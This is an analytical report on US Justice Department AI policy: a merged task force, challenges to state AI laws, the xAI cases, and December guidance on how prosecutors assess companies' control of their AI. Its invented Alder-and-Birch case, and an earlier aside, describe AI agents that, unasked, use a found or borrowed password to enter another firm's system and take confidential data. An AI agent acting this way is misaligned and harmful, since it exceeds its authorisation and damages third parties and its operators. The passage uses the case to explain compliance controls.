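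On 4 September the judge refused to block the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had been slow to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He also found "without hesitation" that the balance of equities favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. He did not address whether xAI was likely to win its First Amendment claim, so the ruling doesn't settle the department's arguments either. xAI appealed the same day.

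### State laws that the unit left alone

Between January and October, the department is known to have joined one suit and filed its views in another. It is not known to have brought its own suit against a state AI law, and no court is known to have ruled on the merits of its arguments.

It had other possible targets. xAI was also fighting a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. A judge refused to block that law and xAI appealed, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*, but the department is not known to be involved in the case. California also requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Such a rule affects how companies run their most advanced models everywhere, so it is a better test of the commerce argument than Minnesota's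 ban.

If the aim was to discourage new state laws, it had limited success. Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the December order. Their newer bills were narrower, covering subjects such as children's use of chatbots and employers' use of AI. Levy linked that change to governors who had vetoed or otherwise stopped broader bills because they seemed too hard on the industry. The threat of federal lawsuits may also have made states more cautious, but the department has made so few filings that this effect is hard to separate from that of the governors' opposition.

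### What the October memo transfers

The October memo reportedly moves the old unit's staff, records and current work into the new task force. The move may change few people's jobs, since the old unit was made up of representatives from other offices. The current work presumably includes the Colorado suit, in which the United States is a party, and any further filing in xAI's Minnesota appeal.

Stanciuc used the word "absorb" to describe the merger, which suggests that the AI Litigation Task Force no longer exists separately, although Blanche could keep it as a subgroup. Keeping the old name would be awkward because agencies must now write "SI" instead of "AI" in new documents.

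Who decides whether to sue a state is less clear. Blanche has the legal power to decide, regardless of the memo. Woodward will probably handle the routine decisions because he supervises the Civil and Civil Rights divisions. Weiss has had no known part in the state cases. If the department loses a case, the Solicitor General must decide whether to appeal. The Solicitor General's office had a seat in the old unit but is not known to have one now.

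| | AI Litigation Task Force | Super Intelligence Task Force |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Only to challenge state AI laws | To coordinate criminal and civil work on AI, now including challenges to state laws |
| Leaders | Attorney General or a designee as chair; Associate Attorney General as vice chair | Woodward and Weiss, reportedly with Blanche as a third co-chair |
| Members | Civil Division; offices of the Deputy Attorney General, Associate Attorney General and Solicitor General; others by appointment | Reportedly five divisions, not publicly identified |
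| White House consultations | Four named advisers, about state laws that might deserve a challenge | The White House Force, as the department's main point of contact |

The change in whom the department consults could affect which state laws it challenges. Under the January memo, the advisers were to discuss state laws that warranted a challenge. The White House Force has a much broader agenda, and its members disagree about regulation. Bessent, who has favoured some oversight, might be less eager than Sacks for the department to sue a state over safety rules. It is unclear whether the new task force must still consult the four advisers.

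### "Sole responsibility" and the executive order

On a literal reading, the merger does not fit the December order. Trump required a task force with a "sole" responsibility, and the body that now does its work has several. The restriction also had a practical purpose, because a busy coordinating body might put the search for vulnerable state laws aside when a large fraud case needs attention, and lawyers assigned only to that search will not.

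Blanche can reasonably defend the merger on two grounds. First, Trump ordered the Attorney General to establish the unit, and Bondi did so, but section 3 does not say how long it must last. Second, Trump has changed his priorities since December. He moved AI-facilitated cybercrime up the list in June and created the White House Force in October, so combining the department's AI work under one leadership arguably follows his later instructions. If Trump disagreed, he could tell Blanche to separate the two again.

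A state could hardly use the mismatch as a defense in court. Like most executive orders, this one creates no rights that outsiders can enforce. The Attorney General's power to sue comes from statute and does not depend on which internal group recommended the case. Blanche could remove the doubt by keeping a subgroup that works only on state laws, or Trump could do so by amending one sentence of the order.

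### Policing AI while attacking state rules

It is harder to say whether one body can credibly do both jobs. Supporters see them as a single policy, in which the federal government punishes people who use AI to commit crimes and protects developers from rules that would slow them down. Woodward combined the two aims on 3 December, when he told companies that the Department of Justice wanted them to adopt the technology safely and to prevent people from being "inadvertently victimized". Brett Shumate, who heads the Civil Division, defended the challenges to state laws in April, arguing that laws like Colorado's force AI models to produce false results and threaten national and economic security.

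The department has also long enforced federal law while suing states that regulate the same subject. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), it persuaded the Supreme Court to strike down most of the disputed parts of a state immigration law, and it continued to enforce federal immigration law itself. The case is a weaker precedent for AI because the department was defending a detailed system of immigration statutes that Congress had already passed. If the department defeats a state AI law, there may be no federal rule to replace it.

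Critics dispute the campaign's legality and motives. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the December order an "illegal power grab" and introduced a bill to block it, CBS News reported. After the task force launched in November, Begeek's *Aux États-Unis, le vocabulaire de l'IA devient une affaire politique* (2026) questioned its credibility, citing accusations against Blanche and pressure on big technology companies.

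The critics' best example is Minnesota. Federal law already punishes some uses of AI to make sexual images, but advocates say it has not done enough to curb the problem, according to Klasfeld (2026). Minnesota tried to stop the same abuse at its source, and the department helped the company resisting the law. The department's lawyers can fairly answer that they objected to the law's breadth and did not defend the images. Prosecutors can still charge a user who publishes such an image.

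The conflict would be greater if prosecutors wanted to investigate xAI itself. The company has been the plaintiff in both state cases the department has supported, and Musk signed the Accord with Trump. Woodward and Weiss, who now lead both kinds of work, might then have to coordinate an inquiry into xAI while lawyers under them argued on its side in court. No such inquiry is known.

State rules can also be useful to federal prosecutors. Suppose a developer reports a serious incident to California, as state law requires, and later tells investors that its models have never caused trouble. The report could be the best evidence in a securities fraud case. If the department had persuaded a court to strike down the reporting rule, the developer might never have written the report. Weiss has urged companies to "welcome independent testing", and Massachusetts lawmakers are negotiating a bill that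 could require independent evaluations of AI models. The task force could consistently support voluntary testing and oppose a mandate, but it would then be asking a court to strike down a requirement to do what its co-chair recommends.

Suing states may also make them somewhat less willing to cooperate with the department. State attorneys general often hear from victims first and share evidence with federal prosecutors in fraud cases. Ellison's office might be slower to help a task force whose lawyers had opposed its law. The risk is smaller if the department challenges only rules that have little to do with crime, such as a duty to explain why a bank's software refused a loan. Blanche could also keep the lawyers who work on state laws away from investigations of the companies those laws cover, as law firms do with teams whose clients have conflicting interests.

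## How prosecutors will judge a company's control of its AI

When prosecutors investigate a company over something its AI did, they will want to know how well the company controlled the system. The December guidance suggests questions for them to ask. The guidance isn't binding on companies, but older rules on corporate crime give companies good reason to take it seriously.

### Why a compliance program matters

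Federal courts can convict a company of an employee's crime if the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The Supreme Court approved this kind of liability in *New York Central v. United States* (1909), a case about illegal rebates on sugar shipments.

A company can't escape conviction just by showing that it had forbidden the conduct. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a hotel's purchasing agent threatened to stop buying from a supplier that wouldn't contribute to a local association promoting conventions. Managers had told the agent not to take part in any boycott, but an appeals court upheld Hilton's conviction.

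Because the legal test is so easy to meet, much depends on prosecutors. They have discretion over whether and how to hold a company responsible, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' commentary. A good compliance program gives them a reason to be lenient. According to the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), a guide for prosecutors, they weigh the program when they investigate, decide on charges and negotiate a plea or other agreement. They consider its quality at the time of both the offence and the charging decision, so improving its controls after an incident can still help a company.

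Prosecutors can close the case, agree not to prosecute if the company meets certain conditions, or insist on a guilty plea. They can also sign a deferred prosecution agreement, under which they file charges but suspend them while the company keeps its promises, usually for about three years. Those promises normally include better controls.

A good program can also reduce the fine. Under the federal Sentencing Guidelines, a judge multiplies a base fine by a range that depends on the company's culpability score. Every company starts with five points, which corresponds to a range of 1 to 2 times the base fine. An effective compliance program takes off three points and lowers the range to between 0.4 and 0.8. If the base fine were $10 million, the recommended fine would fall from $10–20 million to $4–8 million. But the Sentencing Commission reported in 2022 that only 11 of nearly 5,000 organizations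 sentenced since 1992 had received this reduction. Companies with strong programs are more likely to benefit earlier, when prosecutors decide what to charge.

Some settlements require the company to pay for an independent monitor to check its controls. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025) reports that under a May 2025 policy, prosecutors should impose a monitor only when, without one, a company "cannot be expected to implement an effective compliance program" or prevent repeat misconduct. A company that already controlled its AI well would have a strong argument against a monitor.

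### The 2024 questions about AI

The Criminal Division added questions about AI to its guide in September 2024. Nicole Argentieri, who then headed the division, announced the change in a speech that appears in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *DOJ Announces Revisions to Corporate Compliance Guidance*. One of her examples was an employee using AI to forge approvals and documents. Prosecutors would ask whether the company was vulnerable to such a scheme and had tools to detect it.

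The questions cover the AI a company uses in its business and the AI it uses for compliance, such as software that flags suspicious payments. According to Jenner & Block's *Key Insights from DOJ’s September 2024 Update*, prosecutors should ask how the company ensures that its AI "is used only for its intended purposes", how it monitors and tests the system, and what human decision-making it uses to assess the results. A bank that let AI approve loans might have to show how often experienced loan officers reviewed the AI's decisions.

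Prosecutors may also compare the resources a company gives its business and its compliance staff. Daniel Kahn, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, said the day after the update that the department would want to understand any disparity, Corporate Compliance Insights reported. A retailer that set its prices with advanced AI but looked for fraud by hand in spreadsheets would have to explain the difference.

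Lawyers soon turned these questions into practical advice. In March 2026, *AI and Corporate Compliance* (Blikshteyn, Newman and Issar, 2026) recommended testing, monitoring, audit trails and a plan for handling incidents. A company that followed this advice would already have much of what the December guidance describes.

### What the December guidance adds

Blanche addressed the nine-page memorandum to federal prosecutors across the department, whereas the 2024 questions came from a single division. The memorandum is entirely about AI, which the 2024 questions treated as one risk among many.

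It covers companies that "develop, deploy, or use" AI, according to the Department of Justice. That could include the laboratory that trains a model, the software firm that builds a booking assistant on it, and the hotel that puts the assistant on its website. The hotel would not need the same controls as the laboratory, because prosecutors are supposed to judge a company's compliance program against the risks that company faces.

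#### Authority, monitoring and management

According to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), companies should be ready to explain what they have authorized their AI to do, which tools they use to track and reduce risks, and how managers learn of and respond to incidents. Prosecutors will also consider whether senior leaders appear to understand the risks and have chosen suitable controls.

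The question about authority matters most for AI agents, which can log in to accounts, send messages and spend money. A company might let a purchasing agent read price lists but require a person to approve any order above $1,000. It could write this limit into the agent's instructions or give the agent an account that can't place larger orders.

The account limit is safer, but neither would satisfy prosecutors on its own. Smalley quotes the memo's warning that "technical permissions and instructions to 'follow the law' do not by themselves establish effectiveness". An agent with a restricted account may find a colleague's password and use that account instead. The company therefore also needs a way to notice when a limit has failed, and someone with the power to stop the agent.

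Blanche cites the Accord for the principle that companies should have rigorous internal controls and should find and fix problems quickly. The Accord is voluntary, but prosecutors may now refer to it even when assessing companies that had no part in it.

#### Reconstructing what happened

The guidance also tells prosecutors to ask whether a company can use its records to give a reliable account of people's instructions, decisions and warnings, as well as of what the AI itself did, according to Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*. If an agent broke into a competitor's server, the records might show whether an employee had told it to, and that evidence could clear or convict the company.

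Blanche singles out zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider of an AI model does not store a customer's prompts or the model's answers, with some exceptions. Hospitals and law firms like it because it keeps confidential information off another company's computers. The guidance does not forbid it, but prosecutors may ask a company to justify it. A hospital could answer that it keeps its own secure log of what its agents do.

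Detailed logs also create risks, because they may contain personal data that thieves could steal, and opponents in a lawsuit may demand them. Sidley describes a recent Delaware Court of Chancery case in which the judge had both the official minutes of board meetings and AI-generated transcripts, and cited the transcripts when assessing the directors' motives. Some lawyers will conclude that a company should keep fewer records, but the December guidance gives companies a reason to keep more, at least for agents that can do serious damage.

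#### Independent testing

Weiss favours independent testing, but the memo does not require any particular testing method. A small firm could reasonably rely on its supplier's tests and a few checks of its own. An outside test would be much more valuable for a developer whose agents can find software vulnerabilities, since prosecutors would not have to rely on the developer's own claims about the system.

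A test can also hurt a company that ignores the results. Suppose an outside tester warned in March that an agent could reach the open internet, and the company did nothing before the agent attacked someone in June. The tester's report would show that managers knew about the weakness, and prosecutors would ask why the company hadn't fixed it.

### Credit for detection and self-reporting

A company can receive credit even when its controls did not prevent the misconduct. According to a passage that Smalley quotes, prosecutors "may credit" a program that devotes appropriate attention and resources to AI. If a company detects the problem early enough to fix and report it, that can strongly support a finding that the program worked.

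The department's general policy on self-reporting makes this more valuable. On 10 March 2026, the department adopted a single policy for corporate criminal cases in all its components except the Antitrust Division, according to Sidley. The new policy replaced those of individual components, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Issues First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy, Superseding Component-Specific Programs* (2026).

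The new policy copies the Criminal Division's earlier one almost word for word. Under the division's May 2025 version, prosecutors would decline to charge a company that voluntarily reported misconduct, cooperated fully and fixed the problem, unless there were aggravating circumstances such as especially serious harm. The company still had to give up its illegal profits and compensate victims. If it acted in good faith but reported too late to qualify, it could usually avoid charges through an agreement and have its fine cut by 75%.

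The head of the Criminal Division has signalled that companies should report sooner, according to Sidley's *Don't Wait*. That may be difficult in AI cases, because engineers might need weeks to find out whether an agent malfunctioned or an employee misused it. Good logs would help them find out faster.

Companies have the least incentive to report accidents. Prosecutors reward companies for reporting crimes, but an AI system's unplanned act may not be a crime. A company that reports such an act gains little leniency, because it faced little risk of prosecution, and it invites questions about its other systems. Its lawyers might advise it to repair the fault and tell the victim but not the department. The company has more reason to report if it suspects that an employee encouraged or profited from the act.

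### Unplanned behaviour and wilful blindness

On the cover page, Blanche states that the guidance "creates no new legal obligations" and does not require any particular technology, recordkeeping procedure or compliance structure. He says the department will not act as a "general regulator" of AI. A regulator can set rules and penalize a company for breaking them before anyone is hurt, whereas prosecutors need evidence of a crime under existing law.

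The memo also confirms that unplanned AI behaviour does not by itself create criminal liability. This follows from the ordinary rules, which treat software as a tool of the people who use it. An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, because a legal agent must be a person or an organization. A court can attribute a theft to a company if its purchasing manager steals a supplier's files for it, but if software takes the files, prosecutors must still find a person at the company with the state of mind that the statute requires.

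The words "by itself" allow prosecutors to consider what people did before and after the incident. Smalley reports that prosecutors will look for wilful participation or wilful blindness, as existing law provides. A Just Security guide to criminal liability and generative AI explains that a person acts knowingly if they are aware of the facts that make their conduct criminal, even if they don't know that it is illegal. To act wilfully, as export crimes require, they must also know that the act is unlawful. A sales director who told an agent to log in with a stolen password, knowing that this was a crime, would be a wilful participant.

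In *Global-Tech*, the Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind to a fact only if they believe there is a high probability that it exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The manufacturer in that case had copied a competitor's patented deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. An AI company would be in a similar position if it feared that its agents were breaking into other firms' systems and commissioned a safety review, but hid the relevant logs from the reviewer.

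A manager who never thought about the danger is careless but not wilfully blind. Once a company has received warnings, as OpenAI had before the Hugging Face breach, its managers will find it harder to explain why they didn't know about the danger.

It can also be hard to say what a company knew, because the knowledge may be scattered among its staff. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew. Under that approach, a jury could combine an engineer's knowledge that an agent had logged in to a supplier's system with a purchasing manager's knowledge that the supplier had never given permission. Some other courts have been reluctant to combine knowledge in this way, especially to prove intent.

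### An invented case: an agent with another firm's password

Suppose two distributors of machine parts, Alder and Birch, each use an AI agent to compare suppliers' prices. When a supplier's public price page stops working, each agent searches its company's files, finds a password that a former employee of the supplier once sent by mistake, and uses it to enter the supplier's internal ordering system. Each agent then downloads a confidential list of other customers' discounts, although nobody at either distributor asked it to enter the system or download the list.

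Alder has good controls. Birch has given its agent access to all shared files, with one written instruction to obey the law.

| What prosecutors ask | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| What had the company authorized the agent to do? | Read public price pages and log in to five named sites with its own accounts | Find the best prices while following the law |
| How did the company monitor it? | An alert went to an engineer when the agent logged in to a site not on the list | Nobody watched it |
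| How did managers learn of the incident? | The engineer stopped the agent within 20 minutes and told the compliance chief that morning | The supplier complained six weeks later |
| Can the company reconstruct what happened? | Yes, from its own logs of instructions and actions | No, because neither Birch nor its AI provider kept the records |
| Had anyone independent tested the agent? | Yes, and Alder had removed most of the stray passwords that the tester found | No |
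| What happened to the discount list? | Alder locked it away before sales staff saw it and told the supplier | Buyers used it in negotiations |

Alder would probably face no charges, because no human intended the intrusion and Alder's staff acted quickly once they knew. Its program was imperfect, since it missed the password, but prosecutors can credit a program even if it failed to prevent an incident. If Alder later discovered that an employee had planted the password for the agent to find, its logs and early warning to the supplier would support a request for leniency.

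Birch is in a worse position, although the intrusion may not be a crime in its case either. Without the missing records, Birch would struggle to show that nobody ordered the break-in, and prosecutors might well interview its staff and search their computers to find out whether anyone did. The instruction to obey the law would help Birch little. Prosecutors would still have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and the missing records don't prove that anyone ordered the break-in.

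The discount list is the greater danger for Birch. Suppose a purchasing manager noticed that the agent had quoted competitors' confidential discounts. An engineer offered to switch on logging to find out where they came from, but the manager replied, "I'd rather not know," and kept using the discounts. That reply would be evidence of wilful blindness. Prosecutors could investigate the use of a stolen trade secret, and Birch could be liable because the manager was doing company business for its benefit. If the manager kept sending the agent back, expecting it to use the same password, prosecutors might also argue that any later intrusions were intentional.

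If prosecutors settled with Birch, they could require the controls that Alder adopted voluntarily. They might also consider requiring a monitor if Birch's managers still seemed unable to control the agent.

### Weiss's aim and the limits of voluntary guidance

At the task force's launch in November, Weiss said the department had a responsibility to "ensure companies exercise vigorous internal controls", J News Network reported. The December guidance does not ensure this, because a company that never comes under investigation can ignore every question in it without breaking any law. Weiss also said in December that companies "must" use AI responsibly by accounting for its risks, but that statement creates no duty that a prosecutor could enforce.

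His aim makes more sense if "ensure" means using the department's bargaining power. Prosecutors can offer leniency to companies with good controls and write specific controls into settlements with companies that lack them. A settlement binds only the company that signs it, but others in the industry often copy its terms.

The task force may influence such settlements. According to Sidley, the October memo lets it ask divisions and US attorneys' offices to notify it when they open AI investigations, and again before they seek charges or finalize a resolution. The firm expects the task force to affect the timing and terms of cases. Woodward and Weiss could therefore encourage prosecutors in different cities to ask for similar safeguards.

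Existing law also requires some internal controls, but mostly for other purposes. For example, companies listed on a stock exchange must maintain controls over their accounts. In 2024 a federal judge rejected the Securities and Exchange Commission's argument that this duty extended to the cybersecurity of SolarWinds, a software company. A similar argument about AI controls would probably fail unless the AI handled the company's accounts or assets.

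The department has limited capacity to pursue companies for weak controls. In a May 2025 memo, it told Criminal Division prosecutors to be "laser-focused" on the most urgent criminal threats, so they are unlikely to pursue a small company over a harmless lapse by its chatbot.

Voluntary guidance has advantages over a fixed rule. A rule on how to supervise agents could be out of date within months, while Blanche can revise the memo as the technology changes. A small business also may not need a rule written for a frontier laboratory. But companies can't be sure in advance how much control is enough. Woodward promised predictability, but prosecutors "may" credit a good program and don't have to. A company that spent millions on controls would have no right to leniency if a prosecutor thought the controls were inadequate.

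### Early reactions

Most of the commentary in the first days came from the trade press. Smalley saw the memo as a reminder of companies' existing duties, issued while the administration faced a backlash from the public and some Republican lawmakers over its reluctance to regulate AI. Robinson, who writes for specialists in electronic evidence, focused on the records companies would need. The headline of Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect* (2026) gives the document more force than Blanche claims for it on his cover page.

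No AI company is known to have publicly objected to the guidance. Companies have little reason to, since it imposes no new duty and confirms that an accident is not automatically a crime. Supporters of binding AI laws are not known to have responded either, though the guidance does little to address their complaint that prosecutors act only after harm has occurred.

Judging by reactions to the 2024 questions, many firms will probably treat the December questions as a checklist, whatever their legal status. The Volkov Law Group's *DOJ Updates Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* described the department's guidance as having "talismanic significance" for companies designing their compliance programs.

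Others were less happy in 2024. Nicodemus, of Compliance Week, reported that the AI questions appeared to make compliance teams responsible for the safe use of AI. Many people in the field thought the department was stating its expectations because Congress seemed unwilling to pass a law. The concern about compliance teams still applies, and agents make their job harder because a compliance officer may not understand how an agent works or have the authority to switch it off. The December guidance partly addresses this by making senior leaders' understanding of AI risks a factor in charging decisions, which gives compliance officers a good argument for more engineers and a larger budget.
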